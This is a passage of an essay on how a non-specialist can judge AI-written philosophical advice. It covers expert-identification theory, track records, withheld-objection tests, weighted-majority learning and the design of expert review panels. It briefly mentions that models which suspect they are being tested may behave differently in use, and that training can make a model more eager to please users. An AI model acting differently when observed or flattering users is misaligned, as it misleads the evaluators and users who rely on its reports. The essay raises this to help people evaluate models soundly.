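His first premise may not stay true. It is already doubtful in parts of mathematics, and in philosophy it depends on the model and the philosopher. But the structure of the argument still holds, and it would apply in reverse if models became the better philosophers.

Eva, Hadsell and Huitt defend the opposite policy in *Publishing Robots*. They argue that because journals exist mainly to spread excellent philosophy, journals should strongly consider an excellent paper whoever or whatever wrote it. In their main example, Bob wakes up to find that he has written a brilliant paper in his sleep. He sends it to a journal with a letter explaining what happened, and the reviewers and editors all accept the paper before they read the letter. They think most people would say that the journal should publish it, and would say the same if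 Bob had produced it by throwing his laptop down the stairs.

That seems right, but in the example experts have already read the paper and found it excellent. The officer can't judge the paper that way. Schwitzgebel agrees that authorship doesn't change whether an argument is sound, but it can change how confident someone should be in an argument she can't fully assess.

Commenters on the post disagreed about how much authorship matters once a journal has accepted a paper. Dale Miller thought that publication in a leading journal makes it much less important. Another commenter replied that even top journals publish papers of very uneven quality, so the author still matters. Both could be right, because authorship matters less when review is more reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of human submissions and 10% of AI submissions are sound. If sound papers are 10 times as likely to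 be accepted as unsound ones, an accepted human paper has an 81% chance of being sound and an accepted AI paper has a 53% chance. If they are 100 times as likely to be accepted, the chances are 98% and 92%.

Authorship is also hard to establish. Eli Alshanetsky warned in the comments that a human-authorship rule would depend on honour pledges and editors' hunches. Braham's colleagues scored between 53% and 66% on a test he shared of telling AI-written hotel reviews from human ones. That is not far above guessing, though longer texts are probably easier to judge. Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) advises referees who suspect AI authorship to pause their review, because the suspicion may bias them, and not to rely on detectors of doubtful accuracy.

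Leiter Reports (2026) gives a different reason to care about who wrote a work: philosophy expresses the outlook and voice of a particular person. This is a reason to want human philosophers to keep writing, but it doesn't help the officer judge whether a recommendation is good.

A reader who already knows that an AI wrote a report would learn more by asking whether any competent person will vouch for it. Eva and colleagues propose a similar test for journals, the *Sponsorship Model*, which requires at least one person to check an AI-written paper, including its citations, vouch for it, and submit it openly as AI work. They also want to limit the number of these papers, perhaps by letting each philosopher sponsor only one a year.

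Limiting each sponsor to one paper a year would make sponsorship much more informative, because sponsors would have a strong reason to choose well. Easwaran reported a conversation with someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers with AI in a few weeks. Several dozen appeared to contain correct proofs of open problems that people cared about, but he thought only about ten were worth reading. Someone who could sponsor all 1,000 would tell readers little by sponsoring any one of them. Even with the limit, Schwitzgebel's worry remains that a sponsor, like any other reader, may accept a smooth text too easily, so the officer should ask what the sponsor checked.

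### Does reading the signs take expertise?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that Goldman's list can't do what Goldman wants, because when a dispute persists, using the signs well takes expertise that the novice lacks. He agrees that these are the right signs and that people already use them.

Agreement among experts counts only if they are independent enough, but scientists constantly have to rely on one another, and how much reliance is healthy varies by field. An outsider therefore can't easily tell a well-founded consensus from groupthink. Credentials don't settle persistent disputes either, because both sides usually have them. For example, Frederick Seitz, an ally of the campaigns to cast doubt on established science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Interests are also hard to judge. Each side in the climate dispute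 accuses the other of being motivated by money, and a novice who is seriously unsure can't easily work out whose incentives distort more.

Philosophers use the term *epistemic trespassing* for experts judging questions outside their field, where they are often unreliable. Levy thinks that a novice who decides between rival experts does much the same with less preparation. On his view, degrees and prizes can help people find experts through institutions they already trust, but can't establish that initial trust. People who trust bad institutions will therefore find bad experts by the same procedure that leads people who trust good institutions to good ones.

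The objection is even more troubling for AI systems. To know how independent two models are, the officer would need details of their training that developers mostly keep private, so even a specialist may not know. The 95% and 90% in the calculation above are invented, and she can't measure the real figures on questions that have no answer key. At best she could compare the models' errors on factual questions. If each model gets 20 out of 100 wrong and their errors are independent, they should both miss about four of the same questions. If they both miss 15, they are far from independent on factual questions, and she might guess that they are no more independent in ethics.

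Still, Levy's argument is strongest where clever people work hard to imitate expertise, which isn't the case for many decisions. He accepts that the signs filter out some bad advice and that reminders to check them sometimes help. The officer has to decide anyway, so a modest improvement is worth having even if it gives her no neutral foundation for trust. She can also check some things with little knowledge of the field, such as whether the system could have seen the data it describes and whether its advice changes depending on who asks. These checks mostly give her reasons to distrust a source, since one that passes them may still be incompetent.

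Grundmann agrees that a layperson who looks for agreement among experts reasons in a circle, since she must first know who the experts are. He tries to avoid this by starting with science as an institution. When it works properly, it admits people with training or talent, stays open to different views, and rewards rigour and criticism. A layperson can provisionally treat its members as minimally competent and then follow their consensus, withdrawing her trust if she learns that the institution has broken its own standards.

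Levy could rightly object that this only extends a trust she already has, but it is a sensible place to start. It also gives the officer a reason to consult philosophers rather than more AI systems, because the models have not passed through a similar process of selection and mutual criticism. However, philosophers have no consensus on many of the questions in her report.

Levy proposes improving the signs. When buyers no longer knew sellers personally, societies developed trade associations, stock exchanges and other ways to show who was reliable, and he wants equivalents for sources of knowledge. For AI, these might include independent testing and public information about which models share training data. A single foundation can't create them, but it can refuse to rely on systems whose developers disclose nothing.

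### Cognitive islands

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen asks what happens when a novice can't judge experts by their results. He calls a field a *cognitive island* if non-experts have no test that shows who is good at it, and it has no link to another field where they do have one. Particle physics is not an island. Most people can't assess a particle physicist directly, but nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen thinks that morality and aesthetics are likely islands, and that philosophy may be one.

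On an island, people have to use their own judgment of the subject to choose their experts. If that judgment is flawed, they tend to choose experts with similar flaws, who then make their judgment worse. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*. A conscientious person doing her best can fall into one, even without dishonesty or a manipulative leader.

Suppose the officer is an accountant who takes precise figures as a sign of careful thought, so she prefers the AI system that puts a number on every moral claim. After reading several of its reports, she finds a philosopher evasive because he says that some values can't be compared, and she stops consulting him. Her next choice of adviser will be worse, although she picked the source that seemed most rigorous at each step. An AI system could speed this up, because it is always available and may learn what she likes.

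Nguyen argues that an island can't have a *public licence*, a credential that people on all sides accept, as long as those sides disagree substantially about the subject. Trustees with different moral views will trust different ethicists or rank the same ones differently. So the board can't settle its dispute about the clinics by hiring the best moral expert, because the trustees would first have to agree on who that is.

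Michael Cholbi argues that moral experts are useless as advisers, because non-experts can't identify them and experts don't need them. Nguyen replies that most people are neither complete novices nor complete experts. One of his examples is a friend who reaches the same moral conclusions as you but much faster, so you can rely on her in an emergency. Another is an adviser who keeps giving you arguments you hadn't thought of and later recognise as better than your own. In these ways you can discover that someone understands a subject better than you do, even if the subject has no independent test of expertise.

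The officer has some protection because she has moral views and can tell when a new consideration improves them. But this works best when her judgment is already fairly good, and a persuasive AI system can make a bad argument look like an improvement. She would be safer if at least one adviser regularly disagreed with her, and if she revisited her earlier changes of mind to see whether the reasons still convinced her.

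Some parts of philosophy can be checked, such as whether the requirements for a voting rule are consistent. In the Daily Nous comments, Braham gave the example of showing that a position turns out to be the same as the one it was meant to replace. A model that does these parts well has shown some of the skills the other parts require, such as drawing distinctions and seeing what follows from a premise. But it hasn't shown that it can weigh the needs of today's patients against those of people who may never exist.

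## Building a track record on questions that can be checked

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to judge an expert, and he thinks the expert's past record may help most. But the novice can score the expert's old answers only if she knows which were correct, and if she knew that, she would have little need for the expert.

Goldman's solution is that a statement can be esoteric (only experts can check it) at one time and exoteric (anyone can check it) later. In 2000, only someone with training in astronomy could say whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. If someone repeatedly makes such predictions correctly, onlookers can infer that she knows something they don't, even if they never learn how she does it. Similarly, most people can't say what is wrong with an air-conditioning system, but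 they can feel whether the room gets cold after a mechanic has worked on it.

The record could still be luck. Goldman replies that many expert questions have far more than two possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands, which makes a lucky guess less likely. Luck is a bigger worry when the questions are yes-or-no and there are many sources. A source that guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten such questions right, so if 1,000 sources guess, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. Anyone can make 1,000 AI advisers by varying the instructions given to one model. If a company shows the officer an adviser with a perfect record, she should ask how many others the company tried.

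Goldman admits that novices can seldom get experts' track records. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to research the expert witnesses. The officer is better placed because she can put several hundred questions to an AI system in an afternoon, though they need to be questions whose answers she can check.

### What philosophy offers

Philosophers mostly agree on what each theory implies in a given case, even when they disagree about which theory is true. Suppose one policy leads to a future with 10 billion people at a welfare level of 8, and another to a future with 30 billion people at a level of 3. A theory that ranks futures by total welfare ranks the second policy higher, by 90 billion to 80 billion, while one that uses average welfare ranks the first higher. The officer can write fifty such cases and mark the answers herself. These cases are close to her real problem, since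 the grant report depends on whether extra happy people make the world better.

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has many questions that can be checked. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box, or that box plus an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about your winnings. That means taking only the closed box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, as algebra can confirm. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and the open one adds $1,000 either way.

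Anyone can check the arithmetic in Newcomb's problem, but philosophers still dispute which decision theory is right. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) includes questions whose answers all decision theorists accept and others on which they disagree. Researchers can therefore compare how well a model reasons about such problems with which theory it favours.

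Other theories don't reduce to sums, so experts have to specify what good reasoning would include. *MoReBench* (2025), a large test of moral reasoning, has 150 cases in which a model must reason within one of five ethical theories. A second model checks the reasoning against criteria that experts wrote. The 14 models tested averaged about 65% on Bentham's utilitarianism and 66% on Kant's ethics, but only 58% on Aristotle's virtue ethics. Some models were very uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 28% on virtue ethics, while the best model scored 75%. The officer would therefore learn little from the fifty sums about how well a system handles, for instance, the foundation's promises to its clinics.

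Formal results are another source of questions. *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction with expert advice* (Herrmann 2022) describes a novice who watches two mathematicians solve a problem she can't solve and has no idea who is right. A reliable computer that checks the answers would make them exoteric for her. Lean could do the same for proofs of philosophical theorems, such as a proof that no voting rule meets a certain set of requirements. The officer can check some formal answers without a computer, even when they are hard to find. If she asks for an example of a five-candidate election in which every candidate loses to some other candidate head-to-head, she can confirm the answer by counting ballots.

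### Withheld objections

The officer's greatest worry was that the report might leave out an important objection, and she can test for this more directly. Cotton-Barratt suggested a "science of philosophy" that would try models on new questions while holding back the answers. With objections, it could work like this:

1. Pick an argument with objections that specialists consider serious, and write them down.
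2. Give the system the argument without the objections.
3. Ask for the three most serious objections.
4. Have someone who doesn't know which system wrote them compare them with the list.

*MoReBench* is a large-scale version of this test. Its 53 experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas, and models answer the dilemmas without seeing the criteria. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) shows how much the results depend on the request. Three leading models covered 68–72% of the experts' criteria when they wrote an ordinary answer to a dilemma, and 84–89% when they wrote a list of criteria, as the experts had. A system that leaves an objection out of an essay may still be able to name it when asked, so the officer should ask for objections directly.

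But a long list is a poor test of judgment, because it will include most of the obvious points whoever writes it. When instructed to list at least 20 criteria per case, LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the experts' points, nearly as much as the leading models. With a limit of three, the system has to decide which objections matter.

The withheld list will also be incomplete. In 100 of the dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 instances of a model listing a point that the experts had not, and 2,542 of the experts listing a point that a model had not. So an objection that isn't on the officer's list may be a mistake or a discovery, and only someone who can judge the objection can tell which.

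### Answers the system has already seen

A system that names a famous objection may be remembering it. Suppose 80 of 100 withheld objections were in its training data and it remembers all of those. If it finds 90 in total, it worked out only 10 of the 20 it hadn't seen. Remembered objections are still useful to the officer, who wants the known objections in her report, but they don't show that the system would spot a flaw in a new argument.

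*MoReBench* keeps half of its scenarios private for this reason. The officer could use objections published after the system's training data ends, but philosophers often post drafts years before a journal prints them, and a system with web access can look up the rest. It is safer to ask a philosopher for objections she has raised in seminars but never written up. These may be usable only once if the developer trains on users' conversations.

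Evaluators can also change a famous case so that the remembered answer is wrong. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right only 50% of the time, even evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes. A system that still says the theory recommends taking one box is repeating the answer to the original problem.

Models that suspect a test may also behave differently in use, so it may help to mix the test questions in with ordinary work.

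### Combining several records

Suppose the officer has four sources and a series of yes-or-no questions whose answers come out afterwards. She doesn't have to decide in advance which source is best. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, describe a simple way to learn from their mistakes as she goes:

1. Give each source a weight of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights of the sources that say yes and of those that say no, and follow the heavier side.
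3. When the correct answer comes out, halve the weight of every source that was wrong.
4. Go on to the next question with the new weights.

After a while the weights might be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The source that has never erred then outvotes the other three together.

The method comes with a guarantee. As Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, proves, the number of errors she makes by following the heavier side is at most

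*2.41 × (errors of the best source + log₂ of the number of sources)*

If there are four sources and the best of them errs three times, the bound is 2.41 × (3 + log₂ 4) = 2.41 × 5 = 12.05, so she errs at most 12 times.

The proof compares the total weight with the weight of the best source. The total starts at 4. Each time she errs, the sources that were wrong held at least half of the total. She then halves their weights, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After 12 errors it is at most 4 × (3/4)¹², or about 0.127, and after 13 it would be at most 0.095. But the best source has erred only three times, so its weight is still 1/8, or 0.125. The total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so a thirteenth error is impossible.

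This holds for any series of questions, even if some of the sources are lying. Adding sources also raises the limit slowly. If the best source errs three times, increasing the number of sources to 64 raises the limit only from 12 to 21.

But this guarantee is weak when there are few questions or when even the best source is often wrong. A limit of twelve errors would be excellent over 300 questions, but over 15 it would allow a record much worse than tossing a coin. If the best source is wrong 20% of the time, the long-run bound on the error rate is about 48%, hardly better than guessing. Charikar gives a version with a better bound, in which the person judging picks one source at random for each question and is more likely to pick sources with more weight. In the four-source case, the expected number of errors is at most about 7.

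These are worst cases, and results will usually be better. But the weights have little time to become useful when the record is short. Sauerwald's *Learning with Experts* gives a ten-question example in which three sources make four, three and six mistakes. The weighted vote makes five mistakes, while a plain majority vote would have made four.

Littlestone and Warmuth point out that dismissing a source at its first mistake works well if some source is never wrong, but otherwise eventually leaves no sources to consult. They also describe a gentler version of halving in which no weight can fall below a set minimum, so a source can recover quickly if it starts doing well. This would suit AI systems, because an update can turn the worst adviser into the best within a year.

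Herrmann applies this family of methods to Goldman's problem. He notes that they address a slightly different question, since the novice forms her own judgment from a weighted average of all the experts' answers instead of choosing one expert. For a series of questions, she needs the experts' answers in advance and the correct answers afterwards. Some versions allow for missing answers but give weaker guarantees. Herrmann also advises policymakers to use the weights for predictions and keep their value judgments separate, so that groups with different values can accept the same predictions.

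The officer could do this with the strategic half of her report, where some forecasts will eventually prove right or wrong. But no outcome will ever show whether a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives, so no source will lose weight for getting it wrong. On that question, she can only use weights that the sources earned on other questions.

### Trusting a record too soon

Goldman worried mainly that track records are hard to get and to assess. Huang's *Track Records* shows that even complete, correct and public records can mislead a community of experts. In her computer model, simulated scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads. Each tosses the coin once per round, and everyone can see how well the others have predicted the tosses so far. In one version they learn only from their own tosses, and in the other they also move their estimates towards those of the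 scientists with the best records.

The scientists who listened to the top scorers ended up less accurate on average. Early on, some scientists had good records by luck, and their errors spread because others deferred to them. Opinions then became so similar that nobody could tell good scientists from bad ones by their records. For example, if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who believes 70% and someone who believes 72% will score almost the same. Waiting until the 51st toss before listening to anyone made the group much more accurate. Having half of the scientists pick their informants at random also helped, but less.

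The officer isn't one of the scientists, and her trust in a system doesn't change what the other systems conclude. But something similar could happen among developers if they train new models on the top-ranked model's answers.

Someone comparing two AI systems should wait for a long track record before deciding which is more accurate. Suppose one system is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, with independent errors. After ten questions, the worse system will be level or ahead about 40% of the time. After 100 questions, that falls to about 6%. The person should set the number of questions before seeing any scores, because otherwise they may stop when their favourite is ahead.

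### From checkable questions to the rest

This effort helps with the philosophical half only if success on checkable questions predicts success on uncheckable ones. There is some reason to expect this, because a system can't judge whether total welfare is the right measure without working out what the measure implies in unfamiliar cases, and the officer's fifty cases test that ability. If a system gets those cases wrong, she shouldn't rely on its advice about which theory to accept.

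But people with the same skill can reach opposite conclusions. Defenders of causal and evidential decision theory can all do the algebra of Newcomb's problem, yet they disagree about whether to take one box or both. If two advisers have perfect records on the algebra, the officer can't use those records to choose between them. Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with better scores on the settled questions tended to favour evidential decision theory on the disputed ones. That would be evidence for the theory if skill at the algebra came with good judgment on the disputed questions, but the models may also have picked up the same leaning from similar training.

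Training can also improve a model's mathematical ability without improving its philosophical judgment. Cooper and colleagues point out that a more capable model could have worse philosophical judgment if its developer trained it harder to please users or made it reluctant to question widely accepted ideas. Neither change would necessarily affect its mathematics score.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. *MoReBench* compared the 14 models' scores for moral reasoning with their results in mathematics, coding, general reasoning and popularity with users. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, where 1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly and 0 that it doesn't help at all. On this test, a model's skill at mathematics therefore barely helped predict its moral reasoning score.

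That result is weaker than it looks. With only 14 models, even a measured correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.67. The scores also measured the models' visible thinking rather than their final answers, and smaller models may have scored higher because they spelled out more steps. Zhu and Lazar argue that the wording of the criteria also matters a great deal. They judged that 44% of the human-written rubrics broke *MoReBench*'s own rule on generality, and rewriting these raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

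In their figures, the quality of final answers seems more closely linked to general ability. The three leading models scored 68–72% against the experts' criteria, while four small, older ones scored 54–58%. Cooper and colleagues found a similar pattern when models judged short objections to philosophical positions. Newer and larger models usually did better than older and smaller ones from the same company. But extra "thinking" barely helped, and they suspect this is because models learn it mainly on mathematics and code.

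Judging research plans seems to be harder for models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time, and with so few pairs the model's true rate could be close to that. Some of the disagreements may also be the researchers' mistakes rather than the model's.

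One explanation would fit most of these findings. A model that is better all round is probably better at philosophy too, but one that has improved by practising problems with answer keys may have improved mainly at those. If so, a high score in mathematics should reassure the officer very little. A good score on unpublished objections in population ethics should reassure her more, because the developer is unlikely to have trained the model for that test and the task is close to the one she cares about.

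Even then, she will learn more from a failure than from a pass. Suppose 90% of systems with good philosophical judgment would pass her test, and so would 60% of those with poor judgment. If she starts out 50% confident that a system has good judgment, a pass raises her confidence only to 60%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. She can use the test to decide which systems to stop consulting, but someone still needs to examine the arguments of any system that passes.

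## Convening a panel of philosophers

The officer can pay people with the right training to examine the arguments for her. One philosopher might be careless or have unusual views, so she would do better with a *panel* of several experts who rate the same work, at first without seeing one another's ratings. She would still be using indirect judgment, but she can choose how the panel works, and those choices affect how far she can trust its verdict.

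### Whom to ask

Her list of unchecked claims shows which specialists she needs. The premise that a world with more happy people is better for that reason belongs to population ethics. Multiplying a tiny probability by trillions of lives is a problem in decision theory. The promises to the clinics need someone who works on duties. Few philosophers know all three areas well. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, points out that answering a question in one area of philosophy often depends on another area, so a problem in metaphysics may depend on semantics or even physics. He takes this as a reason to expect much from AI systems, which can search many debates at once. It is also a reason to choose panel members from more than one speciality.

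Specialists usually choose their subject, so those who work on the ethics of the far future probably find arguments like the report's more convincing than other philosophers do. A panel made up only of these specialists may judge the report too favorably. But they also know the best objections, so leaving these specialists out would be a mistake.

One solution, borrowed from commercial arbitration, is for the trustees who like the plan to name two philosophers and those who prefer the clinics to name two more. These four then choose a fifth. This makes it harder for the losing side to say that the winners picked the judges. The panel still wouldn't be neutral, and if Nguyen is right about cognitive islands, nothing could make it so.

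### How many judges

Suppose several philosophers score the same set of essays. Part of the variation in one judge's scores comes from features of the essays that all the judges respond to. The rest is individual noise, such as a bad mood or a dislike of footnotes. The *reliability* of a single judge, *r*, is the share of the variation that comes from the features all the judges respond to. It is also the expected correlation between two judges' scores.

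Averaging the scores of *k* judges leaves the common part as it was and divides the noise by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which simplifies to the Spearman–Brown formula:

*reliability of the panel = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)*

If *r* is 0.3, five judges reach 1.5/2.2, or 0.68, and twelve reach 3.6/4.3, or 0.84.

| Judges | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
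|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The first few judges improve the panel's reliability the most. When *r* is 0.3, going from one judge to five adds 0.38 to reliability, while going from twelve to twenty adds only 0.06. Asking a clearer question can be cheaper than hiring more judges. If it raises *r* from 0.3 to 0.5, five judges are about as reliable as twelve were before.

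The formula is seriously limited because it counts anything the judges share as reliability, including a shared mistake. Suppose every philosopher on the panel is a little too impressed by fluent prose. Averaging can't remove this bias, because every judge errs in the same direction. Say that real quality accounts for 15% of the variation in one judge's scores, the shared taste for fluency for another 15%, and noise for 70%. Averaging the scores of twelve judges cuts the noise from 70 to about 6 but leaves quality and fluency at 15 each, for a total of 36. The formula still gives a reliability of 0.84, but quality accounts for only 15/36, or 42%, of the variation in the panel's averages. Even with a thousand judges, quality would account for only about 50%.

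Finding judges with different biases would help more. If six of the twelve came from a group whose shared taste was unrelated to the philosophers', such as public policy economists, the part due to bias would halve and quality's share would rise to about 53%. This assumes that the economists recognise good philosophy as well as the philosophers do, which is doubtful for some of the thirty pages, though they might be good judges of the step from the premises to the budget.

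### How reliable philosophers are

The value of 0.3 for *r* is a realistic guess. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies of how much referees agree about the same manuscript, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single referee was 0.34, which implies a reliability of only about 0.51 for the combined opinion of two. The average kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.17. The studies came from a range of disciplines, and philosophers might agree more or less than these referees did.

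Philosophers seem to agree reasonably well on narrower questions. In *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), one copy of a language model proposed counterexamples to a definition and another copy repaired the definition, over thousands of cycles on 20 concepts. Human experts agreed moderately well on which counterexamples worked. A model acting as judge agreed with them moderately well on individual items, but accepted about twice as many counterexamples overall as they did. So the officer shouldn't fill an empty seat on the panel with an AI system and treat its score like the others.

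Agreement among philosophers would mean little if irrelevant factors swayed the whole profession. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave pairs of moral cases to more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, to other academics and to non-academics, and varied which case came first. In one kind of pair, someone saves five people from a runaway vehicle either by diverting it towards one person or by pushing one person into its path. People who read about the pushing first were more likely to judge the two acts equally bad. The effect was about as large among philosophers as in the other groups. The order also influenced whether philosophers later accepted the general moral principle that would explain a moral difference between the cases.

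In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers would do better if they stopped to think. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said that they already had a stable opinion on the issue, or that it was their area of expertise.

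Defenders of philosophical expertise can partly answer its critics. In *Philosophical Expertise and the Burden of Proof* (2011), Timothy Williamson compares philosophers to lawyers, whose training plausibly makes them better at applying general concepts to particular cases. He argues that critics need strong evidence before assuming that philosophical training does nothing similar. Some direct evidence also suggests that the training works. In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025), Prinzing and Vazquez used test records for hundreds of thousands of US students and found that philosophy majors did better than other majors in verbal and logical reasoning, even after adjusting for differences at college entry.

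Both results can be true because they concern different skills. Someone can be good at noticing a missing premise and still react differently to a runaway vehicle case depending on what she read a minute earlier. The officer should therefore ask her panel mainly to find gaps in the argument and objections the report leaves out, since those are the skills the training seems to improve. She should give much less weight to the panel's vote on whether line 1 is true.

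She can also cancel out order effects by varying the reading order between judges. Suppose whichever text a judge reads first gains 0.4 points. If all twelve judges start with the AI report, it gains 0.4 points over its rival, and adding more judges who read in the same order won't remove that advantage. If six judges start with each text, both texts gain 0.2 points on average and the comparison is fair.

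### What the judges should read

The officer can learn almost nothing from a score of 7 out of 10 alone, because she doesn't know what else these judges would give a 7. The panel also needs to score other texts of similar length, which might include a specialist's case for the same conclusion, a specialist's case for keeping the clinics, and a second AI system's answer to the original question. If the report scores as well as the specialist's case for the same conclusion, she knows that it is competent by the standards of the field. Comparing it with the case for keeping the clinics also shows whether the judges are merely rewarding a conclusion they like.

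It has become harder to be sure that the human texts were written without AI. If Noichl's estimate in Daily Nous is right, AI helped to write 12% of recent articles, and ten chosen at random have about a 72% chance of including at least one of these. Articles from before late 2022 avoid this problem, but a specialist may recognise them. Commissioning new essays is safer, but it costs more, and the officer has to trust the writers or watch them work.

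### Whether to name the author

In a *blind rating*, the judge doesn't know who or what wrote the text. Schwitzgebel's argument about authorship counts against this, because blinding hides useful evidence. One of the 21 professional philosophers interviewed for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (Ye, Moore and colleagues, 2024) suggested that they may read published texts with more trust and charity because the writers have usually spent a long time on the problem.

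But the officer already knows who wrote her report. If the judges mark it down because an AI wrote it and she then discounts their score for the same reason, she has counted one fact twice. She also can't tell how much of a low score is due to the arguments. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) found that people were less likely to agree with a moral judgment if they believed a machine had produced it. It makes sense to get blind scores first, then tell the judges who wrote each text and let them revise. Both sets of scores are useful, and if a judge's score changes a lot, it's worth asking what she now sees in the text that she didn't see before.

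Blinding works only if the judges can't guess the author. In a 2023 study, Schwitzgebel and two co-authors trained GPT-3 on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asked people to pick Dennett's real answer from a set of five. Experts on Dennett were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing and the 80% the researchers had expected. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a survey of language models in research, concludes that experts can tell AI philosophy from human philosophy better than chance, but less reliably than people had assumed. In the experiments in *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants identified the source of short justifications for moral and non-moral choices better than chance, but less than 75% of the time.

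Blinding is therefore partial. Once the judges have scored the texts, the officer can ask them to guess which ones an AI wrote. If the judges who guessed correctly gave the report much lower scores than the others did, either they dislike AI writing or they are better readers, and their written reasons should help her tell which.

### Scores before discussion, and disagreement after it

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that each judge's noise is independent of the others'. Discussion before scoring breaks this assumption. If one confident member persuades the other four, the officer receives five matching scores that reflect roughly one opinion. So each judge should send her a score and written reasons before learning what anyone else thinks. The judges can then discuss the work, so that anyone who spotted an error can show it to those who missed it, and score again.

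She should keep both rounds and report every score to her board. Five scores of 3 out of 5 have the same average as two 1s, a 3 and two 5s, but the first panel thinks the report is mediocre and the second is split. The reasons for the scores matter more than their spread. If the two low scorers reject the premise that extra happy people make the world better, the panel won't settle that long-standing dispute, and the board should ask whether the foundation wants to bet most of its budget on one side. If they scored it low because the report misstates a theorem, the other three can check that and will probably agree once they see the error.

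Averaging works badly for the second kind of disagreement, because one judge who has found a real gap in the argument should outweigh four who missed it. The officer can send the objection to the other four, without saying who raised it, and ask each whether it succeeds.

### Philosophers who rated AI answers for three years

Few researchers have tried anything like this panel on AI-written philosophy. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment, which followed 16 philosophy scholars and students from 2023 to 2025. Each year the participants proposed questions they thought would best separate humans from AI, reviewed one another's proposals and settled on a final list. The questions included requests for a rigorous argument that we have free will and for a defence of the view that beauty is objective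 despite how much taste varies between cultures.

Eleven philosophy professors each answered one question chosen at random. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered every question in 2023, GPT-4 did so in 2024 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, each time in a new session. The researchers removed the names and mixed the answers, and the participants scored them from 1 to 5 on six qualities they had chosen together.

| Average blind score | AI | Professors |
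|---|---|---|
| 2023, overall | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024, overall | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025, overall | 4.35 | 3.91 |
| 2025, accuracy | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 2025, clarity | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 2025, coherence | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| 2025, argumentative rigour | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 2025, philosophical depth | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| 2025, originality | 3.8 | 3.6 |

The AI went from 0.60 points behind the professors to 0.44 ahead. In 2025 it led on every criterion, by the most on coherence and the least on originality.

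In yearly interviews, the same participants became more doubtful that AI could do philosophy at all. In 2023 many were dismissive, and one called ChatGPT "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024 most had found a use for it, such as sorting through different philosophers' definitions of the sublime. In 2025 they granted that it was good at formal logic but denied that it understood anything. One said that philosophy comes from living in the world, and that an AI has no world and so no real philosophical problems. Another had shown that a model's argument for free will led to an absurd result, and complained that the model only repeated itself or brought in an irrelevant theory. In a questionnaire, attitudes similarly improved from 2023 to 2024 and then dipped in 2025.

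The scores are weaker evidence than they look. Only four of the 16 participants had a doctorate when the study began, so most of the judges had less training than the professors they were marking. The professors had reasons not to try hard, because they were paid 40 yuan a year, about six dollars, and could draw a question outside their specialty, such as a logician getting the one about beauty. There were only eleven human answers a year. If their quality varied with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the professors' average would have a margin of error of about 0.47 points, slightly more than the AI's lead in 2025. The preprint describes its data analysis as ongoing and reports the averages without significance tests. It also isn't clear how many people gave the 2025 scores, since the text implies that 12 participants remained but the table lists 14.

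It is also odd that the professors' scores rose by 0.46 points in three years, since the same eleven people wrote the answers. Perhaps the questions became easier, the judges became more generous, or the professors improved with practice. Some professors may also have started using AI, and the procedure Meng and colleagues describe has no safeguard against this.

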